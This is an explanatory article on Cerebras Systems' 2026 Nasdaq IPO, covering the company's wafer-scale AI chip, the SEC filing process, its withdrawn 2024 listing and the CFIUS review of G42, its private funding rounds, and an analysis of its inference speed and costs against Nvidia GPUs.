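# The Cerebras IPO: the April 2026 filing to list on Nasdaq

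## What is Cerebras, and what did it file in April 2026?

Cerebras Systems is a computer company based in Sunnyvale, California, that designs processors for artificial intelligence. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut the copies apart. Cerebras instead makes one square processor, about 21.5 centimetres on a side, from a whole wafer. It builds that processor into cabinet-sized machines. Some customers buy the machines, and others rent time on machines that Cerebras runs.

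On 17 April 2026, Cerebras publicly filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It had first filed in 2024 but withdrew that filing in October 2025. Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each, and they began trading on 14 May on Nasdaq, the New York stock exchange where most large American technology companies list.

### From SeaMicro to a chip the size of a plate

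Andrew Feldman, who runs Cerebras, founded it with Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker. The five had worked together at SeaMicro, a server maker that Feldman and Lauterbach started in 2007 and that the chip company AMD bought in 2012 for $334 million. The founders date the idea for Cerebras to 2015 in the letter that opens the final prospectus, which Cerebras (2026) issued on 13 May. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) dates the company's start to 2016, when venture investors put in the first $27 million.

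The founders bet that AI would need its own kind of chip, and that the slow part of AI computing would be moving data between chips. Keeping the work on one enormous chip avoids much of that movement. Other companies had tried to sell wafer-sized chips and failed, and Cerebras nearly failed too. It was spending about $8 million a month, and spent some $200 million on packaging alone, which meant fixing the silicon to a circuit board, getting power in and getting heat out without cracking anything. It had a working version in July 2019, and delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022.

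Few customers wanted Cerebras's early products. The buyers were mostly government laboratories, such as Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, and drug companies, such as GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca. Investors had put $720 million into Cerebras by November 2021, but its 2022 revenue was $24.6 million. The founders acknowledge in their letter that their products "struggled to find a home".

Sales grew quickly after G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, agreed in July 2023 to pay around $100 million for the first of a planned series of supercomputers. Revenue rose to $78.7 million in 2023 and $290.3 million in 2024. In August 2024 Cerebras opened an online service that let software developers send requests to AI models running on its machines. The service brought the company into the inference business, on which it bases most of its pitch to investors.

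### Training, inference, tokens and megawatts

*Training* is the process of making an AI model: a computer processes huge amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. In 2023, Cerebras released a language model called Jais together with a G42 subsidiary and an Abu Dhabi university. Making Jais required training, and each reply it writes to a user requires inference. A developer trains each version of a model roughly once, but the cost of inference grows with every question users ask.

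A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about as long as a short word. Tokens are the usual measure of speed, and often of price. A 600-token answer takes six seconds at 100 tokens a second and less than half a second at 1,500. Few people mind waiting six seconds, but many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a programming assistant may produce tens of thousands of tokens before it shows a result. Producing 30,000 tokens takes five minutes at the slower speed and 20 seconds at the faster one. Cerebras argues in the prospectus that people will pay for faster answers.

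The rival product is the *GPU*, or graphics processing unit, a market that Nvidia dominates. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images on screens, which requires many simple calculations at the same time, and AI turned out to require the same thing. Cerebras mainly compares its processor with Nvidia's B200 chip, which has about one fifty-eighth of the area, and it advertises inference "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU systems. In the small print of its April announcement, the company says its speed comparisons come from outside benchmarks or its own tests, and warns that results vary with the model and the workload.

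Buyers and sellers of large-scale AI computing measure it in *megawatts*, a unit of electrical power, because electricity is often the scarce resource. A data centre has a fixed connection to the grid, and its owner can replace the chips inside far more easily than enlarge the connection. Andromeda, a supercomputer that Cerebras assembled in 2022 from 16 of its second-generation processors, draws about half a megawatt. The contract that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed with Cerebras in December 2025 is for 750 megawatts, which would power 24,000 processors at Andromeda's rate. This is only a rough estimate, since newer processors draw different amounts of power, and a figure in megawatts doesn't show how many tokens they produce.

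### How a US company sells shares to the public

Unless an exemption applies, a company must register a share offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, before making it to the American public. The usual registration document is Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* describes as the document investors use to decide whether to buy. The prospectus covers the business, the risks, the planned use of the money raised and the audited accounts.

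Companies now tend to begin the process privately, by sending the SEC a confidential draft S-1. They can then address the staff's objections before competitors or journalists see the draft. A company that changes its mind has not advertised its plans, an advantage noted on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' commentary. Cerebras submitted its draft on 22 December 2025. FinancialReports' *Cerebras Systems Inc*, a dated list of the company's filings, has another entry for 31 March 2026, probably a revised draft. The filing was confidential, but people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg about it in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026).

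Cerebras then filed its public S-1 on 17 April. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) requires a company to publish its registration statement, along with all the confidential drafts, at least 15 days before it starts its roadshow, the round of presentations to large investors. Cerebras announced its roadshow on 4 May, 17 days after the public filing. That was only two days more than the minimum, which suggests that by mid-April the company and its banks had already decided to sell and were waiting out the required period.

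SEC staff review the document throughout, as the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes. They send comments, and the company answers each one by letter and amends the filing where necessary, which may take several rounds. The staff look for missing, unclear or non-compliant disclosure, but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The company and the others who prepared the document remain responsible for its accuracy. The SEC publishes the comments and replies no sooner than 20 business days after it clears the offering, so people who bought Cerebras shares in May could not yet read them.

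Each amended version is called an S-1/A. The important one is usually the amendment that adds a number of shares and a price range, because investors can then work out what the whole company would be worth. Cerebras filed that amendment on 4 May and announced that it proposed to sell 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each. A week later it issued another *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), now for 30 million shares, with the standard warning on the front that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

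During the roadshow, the underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, ask investors how many shares they would take and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. Once the SEC declares the registration effective, the company settles the final price on the banks' advice. The banks typically earn a percentage of the money raised, so they benefit from a high price, but they also have to please the clients who buy the shares, who would like a low one. The company then files a final prospectus that includes the price, and trading begins. Cerebras's final prospectus is dated 13 May, and its shares began trading the next day.

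Most ordinary investors can buy only at that last stage, at the market price, because underwriters place most IPO shares with funds and wealthy clients. Founders, employees and earlier investors commonly promise not to sell for a period, typically 180 days. So in the first weeks few shares trade besides those sold in the IPO, and if demand is strong, the shortage can push the price up steeply.

Cerebras went through a lighter version of this process because it counts as an "emerging growth company", meaning one with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Such a company needs two years of audited accounts instead of three, and for up to five years it can go without a separate auditor's assessment of its internal financial controls. It loses the status when its revenue reaches the threshold, which may happen soon for Cerebras given the contracts it has signed. The process may also change. On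 19 May, five days after Cerebras shares began trading, the regulator proposed two rules to make listing easier, which it described as the largest overhaul of the IPO rules in 20 years, according to Axios' *SEC announces new rules to "make IPOs great again"* (2026).

### What the April filing contained, and what it left blank

Cerebras (2026) announced on 17 April that it would sell Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and list them on the Nasdaq Global Select Market, the exchange's top tier, under the ticker CBRS. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS would lead the sale, with Mizuho and TD Cowen in the next rank and five smaller firms below them.

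Cerebras had not yet set a number of shares or a price. The S-1 left blanks wherever a figure depended on the price, such as the estimated expense that Cerebras would book for employees' shares when the IPO closed. This is normal for a first public filing, and it meant that nobody could calculate from the document what the company thought it was worth. Renaissance Capital estimated that the sale would raise up to $2.0 billion, and Bloomberg's sources had also said about $2 billion. Cerebras ultimately raised $5.55 billion, nearly three times as much. A company spokesperson pointed to mid-May for the IPO, subject to the SEC's review and market conditions, according to Mugglehead's *Cerebras files for IPO as it takes on Nvidia* (2026).

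The filing gave far more detail about the business than about the offer. Cerebras disclosed that its OpenAI contract was worth more than $20 billion and that OpenAI had lent it $1 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2026) reported the same day. It also disclosed that Morgan Stanley, the first-named bank on the deal, had given it a $125 million credit line that could grow to as much as $850 million after the IPO. Banks often combine the two roles, but a buyer relying on Morgan Stanley's judgement of the price would still want to know that it was also a lender.

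The table below gives the main figures. Net income is profit under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. Remaining performance obligations are revenue the company has yet to earn under signed contracts. The two largest customers, both in Abu Dhabi, are G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which worked on Jais. Quartr's *Registration filing* (2026), a summary of the April document, gives the revenue, profit and customer figures, and MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1* (2026) gives the contract figure.

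| Headline figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $510.0 million, up 76% from 2024 |
| Net income, 2025 (GAAP) | $237.8 million |
| Remaining performance obligations, 31 December 2025 | $24.6 billion |
| Share of 2025 revenue from the two largest customers | 86% (MBZUAI 62%, G42 24%) |

The profit figure needs the most care because Bloomberg Law reported a figure of $87.9 million from the same filing, and the company's own adjusted measure shows a loss of $75.7 million for 2025. The third row shows that Cerebras had signed contracts for about 48 times as much revenue as it earned in 2025. Most of that presumably comes from OpenAI, which was not one of the two customers that supplied 86% of the year's sales.

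## Why did the first attempt to list fail?

Cerebras's 2024 offering stalled before the company set a share price, because the US government was conducting a national security review of G42's agreement to buy a large block of new shares. G42 also supplied most of Cerebras's revenue. The review ended in March 2025, but Cerebras still did not go ahead. It withdrew the filing in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately.

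### A company with one main customer

The first confidential draft, Cerebras' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), is dated 17 June 2024. Cerebras (2024) announced it on 31 July and filed publicly on 30 September, with Citigroup and Barclays leading the offering. The company hoped to raise between $750 million and $1 billion at a valuation of up to $8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia rival Cerebras Systems files to go public* (2024).

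Cerebras's revenue rose to $136.4 million in the first half of 2024 from $8.7 million a year earlier, and the company lost $66.6 million in the same six months, as Bloomberg's *Cerebras Files for IPO as It Challenges Nvidia in AI Chipmaking* (2024) reported. But G42 accounted for 83% of revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, as Cerebras disclosed in the *Risk Factors* chapter of its S-1. All other customers together therefore spent about $13 million in 2023 and $18 million in the first half of 2024. That was decent growth, but a business of that size alone would not have justified an $8 billion price.

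Future sales depended on G42 too. In May 2024 it committed to buy $1.43 billion of products and services, about seven times Cerebras's total revenue in the 12 months to June.

G42 was also an investor. Through an affiliate, it had bought 1% of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). In May 2024, the month of the big order, it agreed to buy another 22,851,296 shares at $14.66 each, for a total of $335.0 million. Cerebras (2024) described these terms and an incentive for G42 to order more in a later confidential draft, dated 29 August. If G42 or its commercial partners placed a single new order above $500 million, G42 would gain an option to spend 10% of the order's value on shares at 17.5% below their recent price. A $1 billion order would have let it buy about $121 million of shares for $100 million.

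So anyone buying Cerebras shares in 2024 would have been betting largely that G42 would be willing and legally allowed to keep buying the company's machines. They would also have had to trust the accounts of a company that had disclosed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, including a shortage of people with the expertise to check how it recorded revenue and inventory.

### Why the government looked at G42

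The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. It can review any deal that might give a foreign investor control of a US business, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024). It can also review a small stake in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor also gains a board seat (even as an observer), access to technical information that is not public, or a role in important decisions beyond voting its shares.

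Cerebras probably counts as a critical technology business, since it needs a government licence to export its machines to many countries. G42's new stake would have been only a little over 5%, but G42 also provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue, and a customer that large can have plenty of influence without a seat on the board. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders do not know which of its tests the staff thought the deal might meet.

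Officials in Washington worried about G42 because they feared that China was using Gulf companies to get advanced AI technology, according to GovCon Exec. G42 cut its close ties with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and signed a national security agreement with the US government to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft approved, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (2025). Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, welcomed G42's reduced investment in Chinese companies, NBC Miami reported. G42 had therefore already made the main concession that Washington wanted by the time Cerebras filed, but it was unclear how far officials trusted it.

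Export controls added to the sensitivity. Under rules that the Commerce Department updated in October 2023, Cerebras needed a licence to ship its systems to the United Arab Emirates, and it had obtained one for its second-generation machines. However, every system that G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or due to go there, so it needed no licence. This protected Cerebras's sales from a licence refusal, but it did little to resolve the CFIUS case, because a shareholder with access to technical information could learn from it wherever the machines were.

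### Taking the vote out of the shares

Under the original agreement, G42 would get voting shares once CFIUS approved. Under the August draft, if approval had not come by 28 February 2025, Cerebras would instead issue G42 non-voting shares with the same economic rights, which G42 could exchange for voting shares if CFIUS approved later.

Cerebras adopted the fallback in its public S-1 a month later, without waiting until February. All of G42's new shares were to be non-voting Class N shares. The two companies, which had voluntarily notified CFIUS of the deal, amended their notice and argued that a purchase of non-voting shares was outside the committee's powers. In September they asked to withdraw the notice.

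This argument was reasonable but incomplete. Giving up voting rights makes it much harder to claim that an investor has control, but according to Mayer Brown's list, access to technical information can bring a small stake within CFIUS's reach even if the shares carry no votes. CFIUS did not immediately let the companies withdraw.

Wang, Cherney and Hu reported on 8 October 2024, in *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*, that Cerebras would probably call off the roadshow it had planned for the following week. Edwards (2024), in *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*, gave mid-October as the planned date for the IPO.

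CFIUS was reviewing G42's purchase, not the IPO, and accounts of the delay describe difficulty selling the shares rather than a legal bar. Buyers would not have known whether Cerebras would receive G42's $335 million, a large sum beside the roughly $800 million that Renaissance Capital expected the IPO to raise. They also would have found the shares hard to price without knowing how much Cerebras might owe G42, its biggest customer, if the government blocked the purchase. The two companies had promised that in that case they would try to agree on a "suitable economic solution" that would give G42 the same financial result as owning the shares, but Cerebras warned in the S-1 that they had not discussed what form this might take.

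Approval seemed close in late 2024, before the Trump administration took office. Cerebras executives hoped the new administration would readily approve the deal, five unnamed sources told Reuters in a story CP24 carried on 25 March 2025. But the post of assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, who oversees CFIUS, was still vacant. Career staff had the authority to approve the deal, though lawyers who work on such cases thought the staff would be reluctant to do so for a company with G42's history until their new superiors had agreed.

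Six days later, on 31 March, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). This removed the obstacle of the previous October, but it is less clear what CFIUS had decided. The Bloomberg Law headline describes the outcome as a sign-off, while EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reported that the switch to non-voting shares had made clearance unnecessary.

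### The withdrawal, and the reasons given for it

Cerebras could then have updated its S-1 and restarted the sale, but it did not amend the prospectus between September 2024 and October 2025 (Renaissance Capital, *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO*, 2025).

At the end of September 2025, Cerebras announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors. Feldman, the chief executive, said at the time that the money would not affect the plan to go public. On Friday 3 October, the company asked the SEC to withdraw the registration, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reported. Cerebras gave no real explanation in the request, writing only that it "does not intend to conduct the proposed offering" at this time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO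 filing after $1.1B round* (2025).

Feldman gave a reason on LinkedIn that Sunday and admitted that staying silent had been a mistake. He wrote that the business had improved and that Cerebras wanted to file again with new financial figures and a new account of its strategy. Newsio carried the post.

Others explained the withdrawal differently. Semafor wrote that Cerebras had pulled the prospectus "amid scrutiny from US regulators". Srivastava (2025) reported in *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Withdraws US IPO Plans After $1.1 Billion Funding Round* that analysts saw a strategic choice rather than a sign of weak demand for IPOs. SiliconANGLE said it was unclear whether the funding and the withdrawal were connected.

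The dates suggest that regulatory scrutiny was not the direct cause of the withdrawal. The CFIUS review explains why Cerebras did not list in October 2024, but according to Cerebras, the review had ended six months before the company withdrew its filing. Feldman is right that the S-1 was out of date. Its financial figures ended in June 2024, and Cerebras had launched its online inference service only a month before filing. But Cerebras could have amended the S-1, so the old figures alone did not require it to withdraw.

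Cerebras probably withdrew partly because it had already raised the money it wanted privately. In 2024 it had hoped to raise up to $1 billion from the public at a valuation of up to $8 billion. In September 2025 it raised $1.1 billion at $8.1 billion without listing, so it could choose when to try again. Withdrawing also allowed it to start over with a confidential draft. No document proves that this was the company's reasoning, but it fits the timing better than either of the other explanations.

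On 22 December, the day Cerebras submitted the new draft, Semafor reported that Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor. G42 remained a major customer. An accounting gain connected with the promised share sale turned Cerebras's loss for 2025 into a reported profit.

### What private investors paid while the public waited

Cerebras sold shares privately three times between the summer of 2024 and February 2026. The valuations in the table are "post-money", meaning they include the cash just raised. The 2021 round is there for comparison.

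| Round | Price per share | Raised | Valuation | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, late 2021 | $27.74 | $254 million | about $4 billion | |
| Series F-1, 2024 | $14.66 | $85 million, excluding G42 | roughly $3 billion (estimate) | down 47% |
| Series G, September 2025 | $36.23 | $1.1 billion | $8.1 billion | up 147% |
| Series H, February 2026 | $89.01 | $1.0 billion | about $23 billion | up 146% |

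In 2024, G42 and the other buyers agreed to pay $14.66 a share, barely half of what investors had paid in 2021, even though revenue was many times higher. Several investors put in $40 million at that price in July and August, and Alpha Wave, an existing shareholder, committed $45 million, so the low price was not a special discount for G42 as a big customer. The 2021 price probably came from a boom in technology shares, and by 2024 investors were probably wary of a company that lost money and had one main customer.

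The valuation for that year is an estimate because the published figures conflict. CP24 reported a valuation of about $8 billion after G42's commitment and a future G42 stake of more than 5%, but $335 million buys only about 4% of an $8 billion company. The September 2025 price and valuation imply about 224 million shares. Subtracting the roughly 30 million sold in that round leaves about 193 million, worth $2.8 billion at $14.66 each.

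Between the 2024 round and September 2025, Cerebras removed the doubt over CFIUS and reported that its revenue had more than tripled in 2024. It also showed that outside developers would use its inference service. Fidelity and Atreides, two investment firms, led the new round. Investors were paying more for AI companies generally, so not all of the rise in its valuation reflects Cerebras's own progress.

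The next jump was nearly the same size but took just over four months. Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*, a profile by a private-market research firm, dates the round to February 2026. Tiger Global led it, and the buyers included AMD, which competes with Cerebras in AI chips. The obvious change since September was the OpenAI contract signed in December, which gave Cerebras a very large American customer. The main objection to its first filing had been its dependence on Abu Dhabi.

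The higher price meant that raising money diluted existing shareholders much less. Cerebras issued about 30 million shares to raise $1.1 billion in September, but only about 11 million to raise $1.0 billion in February. Public investors benefited less from the delay. A share cost $185 in May 2026, compared with around $40 at the $8 billion valuation Cerebras had hoped for in 2024. However, a buyer in 2024 would have had no OpenAI contract to rely on.

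## How does a wafer-sized chip answer faster than a GPU?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read the model's numbers from memory again. Cerebras's processor is fast mainly because it stores those numbers on the chip itself and can read them far more quickly than a GPU can read its separate memory chips. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so each wafer has little of it. That makes it expensive for Cerebras to run large models, accept long inputs or serve many users at once.

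### The limit that memory sets

The numbers are the model's *weights*, or parameters. To choose the next token, the computer works through the weights layer by layer. Each choice depends on the tokens before it, so the computer cannot simply work on several at once. A 100-token answer takes 100 passes in a row, and each pass reads every weight in use. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

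Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can read from its memory each second. In its prospectus, Cerebras gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 140 gigabytes (GB), and a GPU has to read all of them to produce one token. Nvidia's B200 package, which contains two chips, reads about 8,000 GB a second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second.

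Cerebras's current processor, the WSE-3 (Wafer-Scale Engine 3), reads about 21 million GB a second, or 2,625 times as much. The same division gives a ceiling of 150,000 tokens a second. However, a WSE-3 holds only 44 GB, so Cerebras spreads the model over four wafers, each with about a quarter of the layers. The extra wafers do not raise the ceiling for one user, because every token has to pass through all four in turn, and each wafer needs about 1.7 microseconds (millionths of a second) to read its 35 GB.

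A GPU keeps the weights in stacks of separate memory chips next to the processor. These hold a lot but connect to the processor through a comparatively narrow channel. Cerebras uses SRAM, a faster memory that sits on the processor among its cores, the small units that do the calculating. SRAM takes much more space per bit, so an ordinary large chip has room for only a few hundred megabytes. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip holds 44 GB, which takes up about half of its area.

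GPU operators have several ways to get past 57 tokens a second. They can split every layer across eight B200s, which together read 64,000 GB a second and raise the maximum to 457 tokens a second. They can store each weight in one byte or half a byte, with some loss of precision. They can use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Cerebras can use these methods too, but they probably help GPUs more, since memory speed limits GPUs more.

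### Why real speeds fall far short

Cerebras reports 2,457 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model, less than 2% of the ceiling of 150,000 tokens a second. At the reported speed, each token takes about 400 microseconds, though reading the weights should take only about 7.

Arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. The model needs roughly 140 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) put the WSE-3's speed at 15.6 quadrillion operations a second in *Cerebras*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Cerebras advertises eight times that speed, assuming the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. At the lower speed, the arithmetic for each token takes at least 9 microseconds, slightly longer than reading the memory.

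Each handoff from one wafer to the next adds about 5 microseconds, according to Cerebras's (2026) August announcement of its next machine. Even if none of these steps overlapped, they would take less than 40 microseconds in total. Coordination probably takes up most of the rest of the 400 microseconds. At each of the model's many layers, results have to travel across the wafer and cores have to wait for one another.

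GPUs lose time in a similar way. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs in succession, and starting and synchronising them takes longer than reading the memory. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) calculates a ceiling of 3,047 tokens a second for GLM-5, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, on eight B200 GPUs. With ordinary software, the best results on any Nvidia hardware were 181 to 256 tokens a second, depending on input length.

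A newer program called TileRT combines these into one that runs continuously, and it reached 340 to 494 tokens a second on eight B200s. It serves only one user at a time, which is very expensive. But it shows that part of Cerebras's lead comes from inefficient GPU software, which Nvidia's customers can improve without buying new chips.

Cerebras's remaining lead over GPUs is largest for models that use all their weights for every token. Without speculative decoding, eight B200s could generate at most about 1,830 tokens a second on a 70-billion-parameter model, even with each weight stored in half a byte, compared with the 2,457 that Cerebras reports.

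### Turning a wafer into one chip

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the WSE-3, prints circuits onto a wafer one rectangle at a time. Its equipment cannot print a rectangle larger than 858 square millimetres, which limits the size of ordinary chips. For Cerebras, TSMC prints the same rectangle 84 times in a 12-by-7 grid. Wires cross the narrow strips between the rectangles, where a saw would normally cut, and carry data between neighbouring rectangles.

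Every wafer has some defects. A maker of small chips can throw away the faulty ones, but a single fault could ruin a chip that fills the wafer. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave up on a wafer-scale machine in the 1980s after concluding that it would need a 99.99% success rate in manufacturing. Cerebras expects faults and works around them. Xie and colleagues report that each WSE-3 has 970,000 very small cores, of which 900,000 are switched on, leaving about 7% as spares. For each batch of wafers, TSMC prints the upper layers of wiring in a different pattern that avoids the bad cores. Nearly every wafer is usable, although the custom patterns add considerably to the cost.

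Each WSE-3 sits in a machine called the CS-3, which has to supply it with about 25 kilowatts, or around 25,000 amperes at roughly one volt. The CS-3 has 84 power converters behind the wafer, one for each rectangle. The silicon and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, and across 21.5 centimetres the difference could crack an ordinary package. Cerebras therefore puts a flexible connector between them and presses a copper cooling plate against the other side of the wafer. The plate can slide as the parts expand.

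The cooling system pumps about 100 litres a minute through the machine, nearly three times as much per kilowatt as Nvidia's reference design. The coolant has to arrive at about 21°C, while Nvidia's comparable racks can use coolant at 45°C. Outside air can cool a liquid to 45°C for much of the year, but cooling it to 21°C requires large chillers. Cerebras argues in the prospectus that it saves power by moving data over shorter distances, but the chillers must use up some of that saving.

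All this makes the wafer a small part of the system's cost. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server cost about $450,000, while TSMC charges around $20,000 for a standard wafer of this type. The custom power converters may cost nearly as much as the wafer.

Cerebras relies on TSMC to make every wafer, using a single manufacturing process known as 5-nanometre. Burke (2026) warns in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* that TSMC is converting 5-nanometre production lines to the newer 3-nanometre process to supply Nvidia. Cerebras would have to compete for the remaining capacity or redesign its chip. Switching to another manufacturer would probably be slow, because the wiring between the rectangles is part of the production process.

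A newer process would also help Cerebras less than it helps most chip designers, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. According to Xie and colleagues, SRAM takes up as much space in the most common 3-nanometre process as at 5 nanometres. The wafer's memory grew from 18 GB in the first generation to 40 GB in the second, but only to 44 GB in the third. To add much more, Cerebras would have to use space now taken up by cores.

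### Is it really 15 times faster?

The claim of "up to 15 times faster" comes from a test on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Cerebras measured its own speed at 2,457 tokens a second on 14 April 2026, three days before it filed. It compared this with figures that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, published the same day for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Databricks. Those figures ranged from 62 to 164 tokens a second, and Cerebras's speed is 15 times the highest of them.

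The comparison is fair in that Cerebras did not pick the slowest rival, but the prospectus shows smaller gaps for the four other models it charts. One of these is gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis has independent figures for that model from April, in *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, and from August, in *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*. "Low" and "high" refer to how much the model reasons before it answers. Speeds in the table are in tokens per second.

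| Model and date | Who measured Cerebras | Cerebras | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, April 2026 | Cerebras | 2,457 | 164 (fastest of four clouds) | 15.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, April 2026 | Cerebras | 1,735 | 458 (fastest of four clouds) | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B (low), April 2026 | Independent tester | 1,652 | 681 (Eigen AI) | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high), August 2026 | Independent tester | 1,851 | 423 (Google) | 4.4 |

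Cerebras was the fastest provider in both independent tests, and its own April figure was only 5% above the independent one. It therefore seems to report its speeds honestly, but the 15-fold figure depends heavily on the choice of model. Llama 3.3 70B uses all its weights for every token, which suits a processor with high memory bandwidth. Gpt-oss-120B is a mixture of experts and reads far fewer weights per token, so GPUs do better with it than with Llama. By May, Cerebras had dropped Llama 3.3 70B from its public service, possibly because it cost too much to run, as Xie and colleagues noted.

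Cerebras's measured lead depends just as much on which provider it is compared with. In the April test, Cerebras was 47 times as fast as Parasail, the slowest provider, but only 2.4 times as fast as Eigen AI, which uses GPUs. A customer who cares about speed would compare Cerebras with the fast providers, so for gpt-oss-120B a lead of two to five times is more realistic than 15 times.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, Cerebras claimed a higher speed for the model, about 3,000 tokens a second, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025). The later tests used inputs of 10,000 tokens, which may explain part of the difference, since longer inputs generally slow a model down.

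Users also wait for the model to reason, not just to write. In the August test, a 500-token answer took 1.8 seconds on Cerebras, 4.9 on SambaNova (another maker of specialised AI chips) and 6.3 on Google, including reasoning time, though Google began sending text slightly sooner than Cerebras.

### What the speed costs

A model needs memory for its weights and for its *KV cache*, which stores its calculations on earlier text so it doesn't have to repeat them for each new token. Each user needs a separate cache, which grows with the length of the text. On a WSE-3, the caches and the weights have to share 44 GB, while a recent Nvidia GPU package has 288 GB.

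Cerebras can add wafers, but the connections between them are slow. A WSE-3 can send or receive about 150 GB a second, one-sixth as much as a single Nvidia Blackwell GPU such as the B200. At that rate, filling the wafer's memory from outside takes about 0.3 seconds, while reading the same memory from within takes about 2 microseconds. The weights therefore have to stay on their wafers, and only the small results of each stage move between wafers.

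Faster external connections are hard to add because of how TSMC makes the wafer. All 84 rectangles have to be identical for the wiring between them to line up. If Cerebras put more external connections on the edge rectangles, it would also have to put them on the middle ones, where they could not reach anything and would take space from the cores.

These limits affect long tasks. Xie and colleagues recorded about 432,000 requests from AI programming tools and found a median input of 96,300 tokens. Nearly half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, roughly the most that Cerebras's public service accepts. Cerebras plans for an average request of 64,000 tokens, but its records would understate demand for requests above the limit because the service never receives them.

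Large models need many machines before they can serve anyone. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 20 Cerebras systems to accept inputs of a million tokens, and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once. The larger installation would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt. According to the earlier SemiAnalysis article, 24 CS-3s cost about as much as five racks of recent Nvidia GPUs. The CS-3s would have about 1 terabyte of fast memory in total, compared with about 100 terabytes in the Nvidia racks.

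Cerebras machines can still run big models. In May, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public service was gpt-oss-120B, and SemiAnalysis doubted that running anything much bigger made economic sense. By August, SemiAnalysis was reporting that OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, on Cerebras hardware. It expected OpenAI to limit inputs to 256,000 tokens to save memory, although the model can accept a million.

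Faster responses cost more on GPUs too. An operator can serve many users together, so that each reading of the model's weights produces a token for every user, or serve a few users quickly. In an example from Shan and colleagues, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. GPU owners can choose any point along that range and change it later, while Cerebras's hardware makes sense only at the fast end.

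Customers pay more as a result. In April, Cerebras charged $0.45 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120B, averaged over input and output, while the cheapest provider charged $0.10, according to Artificial Analysis. Its more recent page, *Cerebras*, lists $0.39, but Artificial Analysis had changed the mix of tokens in its average, so this may not be a price cut. On the newer measure, the cheapest provider charged $0.04 in August, but it was also the slowest, at 33 tokens a second.

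Some customers will pay more for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was supposed to run 2.5 times as fast, and SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget on it in April 2026. SemiAnalysis is a firm of chip analysts, though, and not a typical customer.

### One chip reads, another writes

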